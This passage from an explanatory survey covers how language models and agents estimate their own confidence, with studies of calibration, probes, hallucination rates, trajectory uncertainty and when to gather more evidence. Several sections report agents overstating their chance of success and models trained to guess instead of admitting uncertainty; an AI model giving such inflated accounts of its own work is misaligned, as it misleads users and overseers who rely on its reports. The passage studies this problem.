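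A model generates a stated percentage the same way it generates any other text. *Language Is an Insufficient Substrate for Quantitative Reasoning* (2026), a position paper, argues that models learn from text how people talk about their confidence, which is a poor guide to how often those people are right. In Meyer and colleagues' test, verbalized confidence nevertheless did much better than agreement, with AUROCs of 0.956 and 0.937. Averaging the two in fixed proportions brought no reliable gain.

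These high figures depend on only eight or nine errors per model. Asking again about the same answers in equivalent words also changed the models' confidence by 0.043 to 0.084 on average. At a threshold of 0.8, these changes reversed 4% to 9% of decisions about whether to trust an answer. In a small check of 100 claims from generated biographies, the models' confidence was only modestly higher for claims that the evidence supported than for claims it contradicted.

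An evaluator can get a finer estimate of a model's confidence from the probabilities of the tokens that state it. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) has the model write "0." and then takes the probabilities of the ten possible next digits. If the model gives 0.6 to the digit 9, 0.3 to 8 and 0.1 to 5, and each digit stands for the middle of its range, the expected confidence is 0.6 × 0.95 + 0.3 × 0.85 + 0.1 × 0.55, or 0.88. The model would usually have written just "0.9".

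### Recalibration on held-out data

An evaluator can correct any of these scores with held-out data, meaning past answers with known outcomes that played no part in producing the score. Platt scaling, the S-shaped correction that Kaddour and colleagues applied to their reviewing agents, has two adjustable numbers, *a* and *b*:

$$c_{\text{new}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(a s + b)}}$$

Here *s* is the raw score, often the log-odds of the stated confidence. If the best fit were *a* = 0.5 and *b* = −0.7, a stated 90% would become 60% and a stated 60% would become 38%.

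Isotonic regression assumes no particular curve, only that a higher raw score should never receive a lower corrected one. It merges neighbouring groups that break this rule. Suppose a model gives 100 answers at each of three confidence levels, 60%, 70% and 90%, and gets 50%, 40% and 75% of them right. The 70% group was right less often than the 60% group, so the method pools the two and corrects both to 45%, while the 90% group is corrected to 75%. Isotonic regression can fit more shapes than Platt scaling, but it needs more data to avoid fitting chance variation.

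Like Platt scaling, isotonic regression does little to improve discrimination. It can change AUROC slightly because it creates ties, but it adds no information that would help rank right answers above wrong ones.

Extra information can improve discrimination. Imagine a model that states 90% on every question and is right on 85% of geography questions and 45% of medical ones. If the two subjects are equally common, a single correction curve changes every 90% to 65% and leaves AUROC at 0.5. Correcting each subject separately gives 85% and 45%, which raises AUROC to 0.72. This gain comes entirely from knowing the subject, since the stated confidence is the same on every question. The correction also depends on new questions resembling the old ones, so there would be no particular reason to trust either figure on legal questions.

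### Predictors trained on past answers

Researchers can also use past answers to train a probe, a small statistical model that predicts whether an answer will be right. The probe uses the language model's activations, which are the numbers each layer computes as the model processes a question. These can contain signals that the model's stated confidence leaves out.

Eusebi and colleagues built probes from eleven measures of how a model's internal state changes from layer to layer, such as how sharply it changes direction and whether later layers counteract earlier ones. They tested nine models on five sets of 10,000 multiple-choice questions. To score a probe, they ranked the answers from most to least confident, calculated the error rate among the answers kept at each cutoff, and averaged those rates. For Llama 3.3 (70B) on questions about document summaries, the average was 0.10 when answers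 were ranked by the probe and 0.30 when they were ranked by the probability of the chosen letter.

The probe was better in 41 of the 45 combinations of model and question set. But on reading comprehension, where letter probabilities already worked well, it never improved the score by as much as 0.01. The researchers tested each probe on new questions from the same set it was trained on, so the results don't show how well it would do on a different kind of question. A probe also needs the model's activations, which companies that sell access to a model rarely provide.

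Fine-tuning instead changes the model's weights to improve its confidence estimates. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* tested a fine-tuning stage called CalibSFT, using the average stated confidence of the repeated samples that agreed on the most common answer. Expected calibration error (ECE) fell from 0.176 to 0.097 on benchmarks similar to the training data and from 0.305 to 0.182 on others. After training, ECE on the unfamiliar benchmarks was still slightly higher than it had been on the familiar ones before training.

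*LLMs learn different forms of metacognition* (Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer, 2026) investigated what a model learns from such training. The researchers trained each of ten open-weight models to predict, before answering a multiple-choice question, the probability it would give to the correct option. The questions covered science, medicine and arithmetic, and the test questions came from different categories than the training questions. To separate knowledge from reasoning, the researchers had the models answer without working through the problem first.

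Before training, the models' stated confidence had an average correlation of 0.04 with accuracy, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 means a perfect one. After training, the correlation was 0.73. Meyer and colleagues' models stated confidence together with an answer, on different questions, which may explain why their results seem to conflict with the 0.04. The researchers also changed how they measured confidence, from the models' words before training to a probe afterward, so the increase can't be attributed to training alone.

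The trained predictions reflected two different things. On questions close to the training data they followed accuracy. Further away, they followed output consistency, which measures how strongly the model's probability concentrates on a few options, whichever they are. If *H* is the entropy over *M* options, consistency is

$$1 - \frac{H}{\ln M}$$

Suppose a model assigns a probability of 0.95 to a wrong option and divides the rest equally among the other three. Its accuracy on that question is about 0.02, but its consistency is about 0.82. A predictor that tracks consistency would therefore report high confidence in the wrong answer.

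On medical questions, the trained confidence of one model, Qwen3.5-9B, tracked consistency more closely than accuracy, with correlations of 0.94 and 0.81. The model often predicted high accuracy where its actual accuracy was close to zero, and it never predicted less than 25%, the accuracy of guessing among four options. On arithmetic, where the test questions were much more like the training questions, its confidence had a correlation of 0.99 with accuracy. The confidence of models trained on arithmetic went back to tracking consistency on science and medical questions.

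Yax and colleagues compare the use of consistency to introspection, and the use of learned accuracy to what an outside observer could learn by watching the model answer questions. Introspection may not distinguish a false belief from a true one if the model learned both equally firmly. Knowing that the model is bad at ophthalmology does not help an observer judge its answers in philosophy. The experiment covers only fairly small models that do not reason before answering, but it gives a reason to expect that confidence training will miss many of a model's firmest errors in a new field.

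### Whether stated probabilities are coherent

Stated probabilities can be tested without knowing which answers are right, because the laws of probability require them to be consistent with each other. The probabilities of a claim and its negation must add up to 1. If someone gave 0.7 to a claim and 0.5 to its negation, and bought a bet on each at those prices, they would pay 1.20 and get back only 1, whichever was true. A specific claim also can't be more probable than a more general claim it implies.

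Freedman and Toni (2025), in *Exploring the Potential for Large Language Models to Demonstrate Rational Probabilistic Beliefs*, tested both rules. They used GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, to write 517 claims of uncertain truth, such as that left-handed people have a slightly higher average IQ than right-handed people. They also had it write a negation, a more specific version and a more general version of each claim, and then checked the results by hand. They asked seven models for the probability of each statement separately, averaging five replies.

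The probabilities a model gives to a claim and its negation should add up to 100%. GPT-4o's total was off by more than 10 percentage points in 59% of cases, and the average across the seven models was 72%. GPT-4o gave the more specific claim a lower probability in 66% of pairs and the more general claim a higher one in 74%. The researchers counted equal probabilities as a failure, which makes the test strict for models that often answer in round numbers. Asking the models to reason step by step made little difference on average.

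These models are old, so the percentages are weak evidence about current ones. Artificial Analysis, an independent AI testing firm, now runs a related test called AA-Symmetry, which checks whether a model's decisions, rather than its probabilities, stay consistent when the evaluator moves or rewords the options or negates the question.

Coherent probabilities can still be inaccurate. A model that gives 0.9 to a false claim and 0.1 to its negation is coherent because the two sum to 1. Incoherence is still a useful warning, since at least one of the two numbers must be wrong, and checking for incoherence takes only one extra question.

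### Why models guess

A model can have usable signals of doubt and still answer every question. Kalai and colleagues blame the way developers grade models. Most benchmarks give one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so training a model to do well on them trains it to guess. A guess with probability *p* of being right scores *p* points on average, while "I don't know" scores zero. Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know" and the other might give partial credit.

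Their remedy is to announce a confidence threshold *t* in the question and deduct *t*/(1 − *t*) points for a wrong answer. The expected score for answering is then

$$p - (1 - p)\frac{t}{1 - t}$$

which is above zero only if *p* is greater than *t*. With a threshold of 0.9, a wrong answer costs 9 points. Answering with an 80% chance of being right loses 1 point on average, while answering with a 95% chance gains half a point. An evaluator can vary the threshold and see whether the model declines at the right times, without asking it for a number.

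Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, introduced a test that does penalize wrong guesses. Artificial Analysis runs it on current models and reports a net score, the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. One point off for each error corresponds to a threshold of 0.5. It also reports what it calls the hallucination rate, which Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* defines as

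$$\frac{\text{incorrect}}{\text{incorrect} + \text{partial} + \text{not attempted}}$$

The denominator is the number of questions the model did not get right. A rate of 59% therefore means that the model gave a wrong answer to 59% of those questions and a partial answer or none to the rest, not that 59% of all its answers are false. The October figures below come from Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) and the November figures from its *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026).

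| Model | Reasoning effort | Hallucination rate | Release of figures |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Maximum | 59% | November 2026 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | Maximum | 55% | November 2026 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Maximum | 50% | October 2026 |
| GPT-6 Astra | Maximum | 50% | October 2026 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | High | 11% | October 2026 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | High | 4% | October 2026 |

Two models with the same rate can differ greatly in reliability. Suppose one model gets 40 of 100 questions right and another gets 80 right, and each answers half of its remaining questions wrongly and declines to answer the rest. Both have a rate of 50%, but 30 of the weaker model's 70 answers are wrong, compared with 10 of the stronger model's 90. Claude Fable 5.2 has the highest net score on the test, 67, and got 79% of the questions right. This implies that it got about 12% wrong, for a rate of roughly 57%. The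 very small model LFM3-1.7B has a rate of only 8%.

The rate also can't separate guesses from confident mistakes, because a wrong date counts the same whether the model picked it at random or was confident in it. Better incentives could stop a model from answering when it has signs of doubt, but they would do less to prevent errors when those signs are absent.

Developers seem to have considerable control over the rate. Google and OpenAI compete on many of the same benchmarks, yet their models' rates range from 4% to 59%, so public grading can't fully explain them. On an earlier version of the questions, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that the rate fell from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% for GPT-6 Astra, with no loss of accuracy. Grading is also changing. In October 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) gave 5% of the weight in its main index to avoiding hallucination on this test and 10% to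 accuracy.

### What the methods need from an agent

The purchasing agent could compute the probability of the words "Supplier B" in its final message, but by then its context contains the calculation that put Supplier B first. The probability would be close to 1 even if the delivery records were wrong, because it measures how well the name fits what the agent has written so far. That text may not mention doubts from earlier steps.

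Repeated sampling requires asking the same question under the same conditions each time. An agent can sample several next actions before carrying one out, but comparing whole trajectories requires a fresh copy of the files, databases and accounts for each run. For example, a booking agent that has paid for a ticket can't go back to before the payment and try again.

Recalibration, probes and fine-tuning all need past cases with known outcomes. A company whose agent answers the same kind of supplier question every day could collect them if someone checks the answers. An agent with an unfamiliar task has no such cases, and if Yax and colleagues' findings carry over, a predictor trained on other tasks would mostly measure how settled the agent's answer is.

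Verbalized confidence needs none of this, since the agent can state a number at any step and check it by asking itself about the opposite conclusion. It is therefore the easiest method to use over a long task, although the number is sensitive to the prompt. To act on the number, the agent also needs a threshold, which depends on how bad a wrong answer would be. A benchmark question can state the penalty, but a manager who asks for a reliable supplier is unlikely to say how much a wrong choice would cost.

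Guessing can be reasonable when the agent can check the result. Artificial Analysis (2025) accepts guessing in coding, where an attempt that might fail is often worth making, but not on factual questions. A coding agent that is 40% sure of a repair can try it and run the tests, but an agent that gives a manager an answer it is 40% sure of may never find out that it was wrong.

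## Confidence over a task of many steps

A coding agent may read twenty files, edit three of them and run the tests before it reports that a bug is fixed. It could state its confidence in each step, but the user wants to know whether the whole task will succeed. Some researchers try to estimate this by combining the uncertainty of each step into one score, while others ask the agent how likely it is to succeed.

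### A trajectory as a product of probabilities

Oh and colleagues give a general formula for combining steps. They divide a task into turns. At turn *i*, the agent takes an action *A*ᵢ and receives an observation *O*ᵢ, such as a search result or the user's reply. The environment state *E*ᵢ contains the task log so far and the current contents of any database involved. The task begins with a specification *E*₀ and the user's first request *O*₀.

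The probability of a trajectory with *T* turns is the product of the probabilities of everything that happens in it:

$$P(\text{trajectory}) = P(E_0, O_0)\prod_{i=1}^{T} P(A_i \mid E_{i-1}, O_{i-1})\,P(O_i \mid A_i, E_i)$$

The state needs no factor of its own, because a fixed rule updates it after each action. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum. If *U* stands for entropy, the total uncertainty is

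$$U(\text{trajectory}) = U(E_0, O_0) + \sum_{i=1}^{T}\bigl[U(A_i \mid E_{i-1}, O_{i-1}) + U(O_i \mid A_i, E_i)\bigr]$$

The first term is the uncertainty in the task and the request. Each turn then adds uncertainty about which action the agent will choose and what it will observe as a result.

Older methods are special cases of this sum. A model that answers a single question takes one action, so the sum reduces to *U*(*O*₀) + *U*(*A*₁ | *O*₀), the uncertainty about the question plus the uncertainty about the answer given the question. Most methods for single answers estimate only the second term.

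A chain of reasoning has several steps but no outside observations, so its total uncertainty is *U*(*O*₀) plus the uncertainty of each step given the steps before it. Researchers often replace this sum with its largest term, its average or its last term, and the results can differ greatly. If four steps have uncertainties of 0.1, 0.1, 1.3 and 0.1, the sum is 1.6, the largest term is 1.3, the average is 0.4 and the last term is 0.1, which does not reflect the doubtful third step.

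### What the sum leaves out

Entropy is never negative, so no turn can lower the total, even though many of an agent's turns settle doubts. Suppose that half of the travellers who ask for a flight on "Friday" mean this week and half mean next week. One booking agent always books this week's flight without asking. Its choice is predictable and adds no entropy, although it is wrong half the time. Another agent always asks which Friday the traveller means. It books the right flight every time, but its total is one bit higher because the traveller's reply could go either way.

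Oh and colleagues want the opposite, a measure of uncertainty that is lower on average for trajectories that succeed than for those that fail. They argue that such a measure must carry uncertainty forward from step to step and also let it fall when the agent obtains information. In the Friday example, the measure would have to track uncertainty about what the traveller wants, which falls from one bit to zero when the reply arrives.

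The researchers tried three existing measures on τ²-bench, a test in which an agent handles a simulated customer's service requests. They averaged each measure over the agent's whole trajectory. The table shows each measure's AUROC for telling successes from failures.

| Model and type of request | Success rate | Negative log-probability | Token entropy | Verbalized confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
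| GPT-4.1 (2025), retail | 51% | 0.597 | 0.580 | 0.575 |
| GPT-4.1 (2025), telecom | 52% | 0.624 | 0.611 | 0.685 |
| Kimi-K2.5 (2026), retail | 45% | 0.469 | 0.468 | 0.523 |
| Kimi-K2.5 (2026), telecom | 97% | 0.645 | 0.664 | 0.580 |

The scores run from 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, to 0.69. Kimi-K2.5 failed so few telecom tasks that its scores there are very imprecise. On telecom tasks, average uncertainty fell more sharply late in failed trajectories than in successful ones, so a drop in uncertainty did not indicate that the task was going well.

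These tests used only the agent's own actions, because uncertainty about observations is hard to estimate. An agent's model can compute a probability for a customer's message, just as it does for its own words. But Oh and colleagues found that these probabilities differed markedly from those of the model that played the customer. Real customers and databases provide no probabilities for comparison.

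Progress also depends on knowing which turns went wrong. Oh and colleagues surveyed 44 agent benchmarks and found that only four evaluate every turn, while most evaluate only the end of the trajectory. Labelling turns is slow because a trajectory can run past a hundred steps, and a person may need a couple of hours just to understand the rules of the task.

### Calibrated steps in an uncalibrated task

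Lin and colleagues show how far wrong an agent can go by multiplying separate probabilities, as in the supplier example. In their two-step task, both steps must succeed, and the agent's 50% confidence in each is perfectly calibrated. Multiplying the two gives 25%. But if one coin toss decides both steps, so that both succeed on heads and both fail on tails, the true chance is 50%. If the first step succeeds only on heads and the second only on tails, each step still has a 50% chance, but the chance that both succeed is zero.

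Steps in real tasks often depend on each other, as in the example of the single coin toss. Most of a coding agent's later edits, for instance, are likely to succeed or fail together, depending on whether it guessed the cause of a fault correctly. The multiplication also assumes that no later step can repair an earlier failure, which is untrue of an agent that retries a failed search or changes its plan.

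Lin and colleagues ask an agent at set checkpoints how likely the whole task is to succeed, and score each estimate against the final outcome. They score each checkpoint separately because pooling them can hide errors. For example, suppose an agent always reports 50%, and 70% of the tasks succeed among its reports at step 5 but only 30% among equally many reports at step 40. The pooled success rate is 50%, so the agent looks perfectly calibrated even though it is too cautious at step 5 and too confident at step 40. The set of tasks also changes between checkpoints, since only unfinished tasks reach step 40.

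This test covered four models, with up to 50 steps per task. Pooling hid overconfidence that appeared only at late checkpoints. The agents' stated confidence also did not consistently beat a baseline that used only the number of steps taken so far.

### Tracing which steps depend on which

*From Sequence to Structure* (Ma, Cao and colleagues, 2026) introduces Relational Uncertainty Propagation for Agents (RUPA), a newer method that tries to work out how uncertainty passes from one step to another. RUPA turns a trajectory into a graph whose nodes are messages, tool calls and observations. Links connect the current step to earlier steps it may depend on, within a five-step window.

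RUPA has seven kinds of link between steps. A step can simply follow another, respond to the latest instruction or observation, repeat an earlier action, extend earlier reasoning, try an alternative, react to an error, or relate to the original goal. The program finds these links by comparing the meaning of the texts and looking for cue words. For example, "therefore" suggests that a step extends earlier reasoning, and "instead" suggests an alternative.

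Each node starts with an uncertainty of its own. For the agent's messages this comes from the entropy of the model's tokens, and for observations it comes from signs of trouble such as errors or empty results. RUPA then averages the uncertainty of the linked earlier steps, giving some links more weight than others:

$$G_t = \frac{\sum_i w_{it}\,(P_i + Q_{it})}{\sum_i w_{it}}$$

*P*ᵢ is the uncertainty stored at the earlier step *i*, and *Q* rises when the current step has drifted from the original goal. The weight *w* depends on the kind of link and shrinks by a fifth for each additional step of distance. Repetition has the highest strength, 0.95, because agents that fail often repeat themselves. Following another step has a strength of 0.35. Suppose the current step repeats one with an uncertainty of 0.8 and follows one with an uncertainty of 0.2. If only these strengths mattered, *G* would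 be (0.95 × 0.8 + 0.35 × 0.2)/1.30, or about 0.64, compared with a plain average of 0.5.

RUPA calculates the history score by adding 70% of *G* to 30% of a fading average over all earlier steps. It then adds the current step's own uncertainty to get that step's final score, which can carry over to later steps.

Ma and colleagues compared RUPA with five other methods on six open models from 2025 and 2026. The tasks came from τ²-bench, Terminal-Bench 2 (command-line work) and GAIA (general research questions that require tools). RUPA had the highest AUROC in 14 of the 18 combinations of model and benchmark. The largest exception was GPT-OSS-120B on τ²-bench, where an earlier propagation method called UProp scored 0.716 and RUPA scored 0.577. RUPA's average over the three benchmarks ranged from 0.577 for GPT-OSS-120B to 0.861 for Gemma 4 31B. For each model, this average was 0.010 to 0.048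 higher than that of the best competing method.

The links appear to matter. With MiniMax-M2.7, RUPA's average AUROC fell from 0.718 to 0.681 when the researchers replaced the real links with random ones, almost as low as the 0.678 it scored with no graph. But the choice of model made a much bigger difference than the choice of method. Plain token entropy scored 0.806 for Gemma 4 31B, far higher than RUPA's score for GPT-OSS-120B.

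RUPA only partly solves the problem of the growing sum. Its formula gives uncertainty less weight the further back it arose, but it can't cancel a doubt that has been settled. If a traveller tells the booking agent which Friday to use, the doubt about the date loses weight no faster than if the traveller had never answered.

### How early confidence becomes informative

A warning is most useful before the agent has spent much time or done any damage. *Last Step Matters* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested how early a warning is possible. Five open models, released between late 2025 and 2026, answered difficult research questions by searching the web and gave their confidence from 0 to 100 at every step. At the last step, this confidence separated right from wrong answers with an average AUROC of 0.85. Halfway through, neither it nor any of four scores based on token probabilities exceeded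 0.60. All five measures were still below 0.70 when 90% of the steps were done.

Li and colleagues attribute the late jump to "path switching". An agent often abandons one line of search for another, and its confidence in the abandoned line is a poor guide to the final answer. In one trajectory, the agent was looking for a headmaster who had taught a future Nobel laureate and later became an ambassador. It reported 70% and then 65% confidence while searching only for headmasters who became ambassadors. It found the right man only after dropping that approach and combining the clues.

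On BrowseComp, the question set whose answers were hardest to find of the three, 87% of trajectories contained at least one switch, and the average was 8.5. Both figures are probably too low, because the program that counted switches looked for phrases such as "let me try a different approach" and missed about a quarter of those that human annotators found. The correlation between confidence and success stayed below 0.15 in the five steps before an agent's last switch, then rose to between 0.3 and 0.5 within five steps after it.

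Coding agents gave earlier warning. On Terminal-Bench 2, the halfway AUROC was between 0.66 and 0.78 for the three models tested. Terminal commands create and change files, so an early mistake can limit what the agent does later. Agents also switched approach much less often on Terminal-Bench 2 than on BrowseComp. The earlier warning is moderately good news because warnings are most useful when mistakes are hard to undo.

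The agents were overconfident throughout the research tasks. Halfway through, they put their chance of success at 77% on average, but they succeeded only 31% of the time. By the last step, their average estimate had fallen to 65%, still about twice the success rate.

### Forecasts before, during and after a coding task

Kaddour and colleagues asked models to estimate the chance of success before, during and after an attempt at a coding task. They tested three models released around the end of 2025 on 100 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a set of large software repairs that change 107 lines of code on average. A separate agent built on the same model as the one attempting the task made each estimate, as in the reviews of GPT-5.2-Codex's work described earlier. Before the attempt, this separate agent could read the code but not run or change it. During the attempt, it saw the first 25%, 50% or 75%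 of the steps. Afterward, it saw the finished repair and could explore the changed code.

GPT-5.2-Codex was not the only agent that was far too optimistic about finished repairs. The table compares the average forecasts with the actual results. It also includes a second kind of review, in which the prompt told the agent to search for bugs before giving its forecast.

| Model | Actual success | Average forecast after | AUROC before | AUROC after | AUROC, bug search | ECE after | ECE, bug search |
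|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 73% | 0.62 | 0.58 | 0.55 | 0.42 | 0.30 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 77% | 0.53 | 0.51 | 0.57 | 0.66 | 0.53 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 61% | 0.64 | 0.55 | 0.64 | 0.37 | 0.24 |

The models were mostly overconfident. Across all models and stages, 62% of the forecasts for tasks that failed gave a 70% or higher chance of success, while only 11% of the forecasts for tasks that succeeded gave a chance below 30%. Gemini 3 Pro's forecasts before the attempt averaged 99%, so they could hardly vary with a task's difficulty.

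Every model's confidence estimates separated successes from failures slightly better before the attempt than after it. Kaddour and colleagues suggest that a plausible-looking repair distracts the reviewer from the task's difficulty. In one task, an agent estimated a 45% chance of success in advance because the repair required the exact name of a browser setting, which it had no way to look up. The reviewing agent estimated 82% after seeing a tidy repair, but the repair failed.

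With so few successes, though, the AUROC figures are very uncertain. The 95% confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.5 runs from 0.49 to 0.78 before the attempt and from 0.42 to 0.67 after it. None of the three differences between the stages is statistically significant, although all are in the same direction.

The models forecast lower chances of success as they worked, but the drops mostly did not single out the tasks that would fail. Claude Opus 4.5's average forecast fell from 58% a quarter of the way through to 17% at three quarters, which was below its actual success rate. The forecast fell more on tasks that succeeded (46 points) than on tasks that failed (38 points). For GPT-5.2-Codex, the lower forecasts reduced expected calibration error (ECE) from 0.32 to 0.19, but AUROC, which measures how well forecasts separate successes from failures, stayed at 0.53. Gemini 3 Pro did somewhat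 better, with AUROC rising from 0.49 to 0.64.

The bug-finding prompt reduced overconfidence in all three models. In one case, a failed repair had added a new book identifier to the list of fields that a library program fetches. The ordinary reviewer gave the repair an 85% chance of working. The reviewer searching for bugs gave it 25%, because it found that a later function would still leave the identifier out of the results.

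For GPT-5.2-Codex, however, the prompt seems to have lowered every forecast by about the same amount, 11 points on successes and 12 on failures. The Platt scaling described earlier calibrated the forecasts much better, with an ECE of 0.01 against 0.30 for the prompt, and it needed no second review. The other two models lowered their forecasts more on failures than on successes, by 18 points against 5 for Gemini 3 Pro and by 16 against 8 for Claude Opus 4.5. This would improve discrimination, but neither difference is statistically significant. A bug search also costs $0.52 per repair, against $0.23 for an ordinary review.

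Asking several models for a forecast would not have helped much. Before the attempts, all three models predicted the same outcome (success or failure) for 87% of the tasks, and only 13% of those shared predictions were right. With the bug-finding prompt, they agreed on 44% of the tasks and were right in 38% of those cases.

### Reasonable choices from inflated estimates

Overconfidence would do less harm if agents ignored their own confidence estimates. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) tested whether models from 2024 and 2025 act on these estimates. They offered each model a series of nine contracts to write short programs. A model earned $1 for a program that worked and lost $1 for one that did not, and it could decline any contract. The researchers chose the tasks so that the model could solve half of them.

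These are the same stakes as in a test that deducts one point for each wrong answer, so a model should accept if it believes its chance of success is above 50%. A model that believes its chance is 70% expects to earn 40 cents, but if its true chance is 50%, it will earn nothing on average. The models' choices were roughly rational given the probabilities they stated, but those probabilities were too high.

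The models could see the results of their earlier contracts, and some learned from them. By the fifth contract, Claude 3.5 Sonnet was accepting about half the offers, and its profits rose. Its stated confidence fell only a little, and it got no better at picking out the tasks it could solve. It earned more because it had become more cautious overall. GPT-4.1 hardly changed its confidence or its choices, and its profit stayed near zero. Every model still predicted success more than half the time, even after failing about half its contracts.

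Barkan and colleagues also followed ten models through 499 longer tasks from SWE-bench Verified, an easier set of software repairs than SWE-bench Pro, and asked for a new estimate after every tool call. All the Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked. Their confidence rose quickly on tasks they would complete, which at first improved their discrimination, but then rose slowly on tasks they would fail too. Only GPT-4o, the weakest model at the tasks, became much less overconfident. Models trained to reason before answering did no better than the rest.

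Kaddour and colleagues, by contrast, found that confidence generally fell during the work. The difference may arise because Barkan and colleagues asked the working agent itself for the estimate, while Kaddour and colleagues asked a second agent and told it to look for signs of confusion. The two studies also used different models and tasks, so neither shows that confidence always rises or always falls. In both, the change in confidence helped little in predicting which attempts would succeed.

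### Better calibration in newer models

In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026 as part of Princeton University's Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL). Each agent rated its confidence after finishing a task. Calibration was noticeably better in recent models, both on GAIA and on τ-bench, an earlier version of the customer-service test. Discrimination generally improved on τ-bench but not on GAIA, where some of the newest models did worse than older ones.

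Results on the airline tasks of τ-bench show how large the change has been. The figures below come from Princeton University's *Claude 3 Haiku on τ-bench (airline, clean)*, *GPT-5.2 on τ-bench (airline, clean)* and *GPT-5.5 on τ-bench (airline, clean)*. Princeton reports calibration as 1 minus ECE, and the table converts this back to ECE. The last column gives the ECE of an imaginary agent with the same success rate that always reports 90% confidence.

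| Model | Released | Success rate | AUROC | ECE | ECE if always 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Haiku | 2024 | 20.5% | 0.41 | 0.67 | 0.70 |
| GPT-5.2 | 2025 | 60.3% | 0.57 | 0.27 | 0.30 |
| GPT-5.5 | 2026 | 79.5% | 0.72 | 0.11 | 0.11 |

The last two columns are almost the same. An agent that always reports 90% confidence becomes better calibrated as its success rate approaches 90%, even if it gets no better at predicting its failures. Most of the gain in calibration on this test could therefore have come from success rates rising toward confidence that was always high. This cannot explain the rise in AUROC, but the estimate of that rise is imprecise because the test has only 26 tasks, which each agent attempted five times.

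The Brier score, where lower is better, leads to a similar conclusion. GPT-5.5 scored 0.156, while a forecaster who always stated GPT-5.5's success rate of 79.5% would have scored 0.163. GPT-5.5's confidence was therefore only slightly more useful than knowing how often it succeeds. GPT-5.2 scored 0.305, which is worse than the 0.239 it would have scored by always stating its success rate.

The heading "Calibration Improves, but Discrimination Stagnates" in Princeton University's *Key Findings* fits GAIA better than τ-bench. A high success rate does not guarantee good discrimination. In Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, which covers both benchmarks, the agent with the highest success rate, 80.0%, has an AUROC of only 0.54.

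Errors in a benchmark can also make agents look overconfident, because a wrong answer key can mark an agent's correct, high-confidence answer as a mistake. Rabanser and colleagues used only 26 of τ-bench's 50 airline tasks because earlier researchers had found errors in the other 24. Leaving those tasks out improved calibration for most agents.

The HAL tests don't cover GPT-6 Astra or Gemini 4, which came out after the newest models tested, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. If success rates keep rising, calibration on these benchmarks will probably keep improving, but discrimination may not.

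### Training on the outcome of whole tasks

Training can improve discrimination, at least in small agents. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* used reinforcement learning to train an agent built on Qwen2.5-7B, a small 2024 model, rewarding it for confidence that matched the outcome of the whole task. On recorded trajectories from household tasks, text games and online shopping, the AUROC of its confidence at each step rose from near chance to between 0.68 and 0.85. In a separate experiment on live household tasks, ECE fell from 0.42 to below 0.12, and the agent did not become worse at the tasks.

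Most of the improvement came from recognizing difficult tasks. After training, the agent's confidence at its first step indicated which tasks it would fail. The agent was much worse at telling a good attempt from a bad one at the same task, although it showed some early signs of this ability in the text games. An AUROC computed over many tasks measures both abilities together. Recognizing difficult tasks is enough to decide which ones to give to a person, but an agent halfway through a task needs to know whether its current attempt is going wrong.

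## Deciding whether to gather more evidence or commit

An agent that estimates a 60% chance of success can commit now or first gather more evidence by running a test, searching again or opening another file. Gathering evidence takes time, money or computing power, and it is worth doing only if it could change what the agent does.

### The value of information

The value of information is how much the expected result improves if the agent learns something before committing. Write *a* for an action, *z* for the unknown state of the world, *u*(*a*, *z*) for the payoff and *o* for what a search or test turns up:

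$$\text{VOI} = \mathbb{E}_o\Bigl[\max_a \mathbb{E}[u(a,z) \mid o]\Bigr] - \max_a \mathbb{E}[u(a,z)]$$

In the first term the agent sees the result and then picks its best action. In the second it picks without looking.

Suppose a coding agent's repair has a 60% chance of being right, and the available tests pass 90% of correct repairs and 30% of faulty ones. Submitting a correct repair is worth 1, submitting a faulty one is worth −1, and submitting nothing is worth 0. Submitting at once has an expected value of 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2. If the agent runs the tests and submits only after a pass, it submits a correct repair 54% of the time and a faulty one 12% of the time, for an expected value of 0.54 − 0.12 = 0.42. The tests therefore add 0.22, and the agent should run them if the resources they use are worth less than that.

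If the penalty for a faulty repair were only 0.1, the same tests would be useless, because the agent would submit the repair regardless of the results. Even a repair that fails them has an 18% chance of being right, so submitting it would have a slightly higher expected value than submitting nothing.

One search often leads to another, so the agent has to compare stopping with the best way to continue, which may take several steps. *Scores Are Not Decisions* (2026), a paper on how agents choose tools, subtracts the price of the tools from the value of the task. An agent should stop only when no way of continuing is better than stopping, and should always stop then.

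### Three boxes

*Calibrate-Then-Act* (Ding, Tomlin and Durrett, 2026) illustrates the problem with a variant of "Pandora's Box", a puzzle that the economist Martin Weitzman published in 1979. One of several boxes holds a prize worth 1. The agent can commit to a box, which ends the game, or check a box first. Each check multiplies the final reward by a discount factor γ.

Suppose there are three boxes, with probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and γ is 0.8. Committing to the likeliest box at once is worth 0.6. If the agent checks that box instead, it finds the prize 60% of the time and collects 0.8. Otherwise two boxes remain, with probabilities of 0.75 and 0.25. Committing to the better one would be worth 0.75, but checking it shows where the prize is either way and is worth 0.8, so the agent should check again. The whole plan is worth

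$$0.8 \times (0.6 + 0.4 \times 0.8) = 0.736$$

Checking first is thus better by 0.136, even after paying for the checks.

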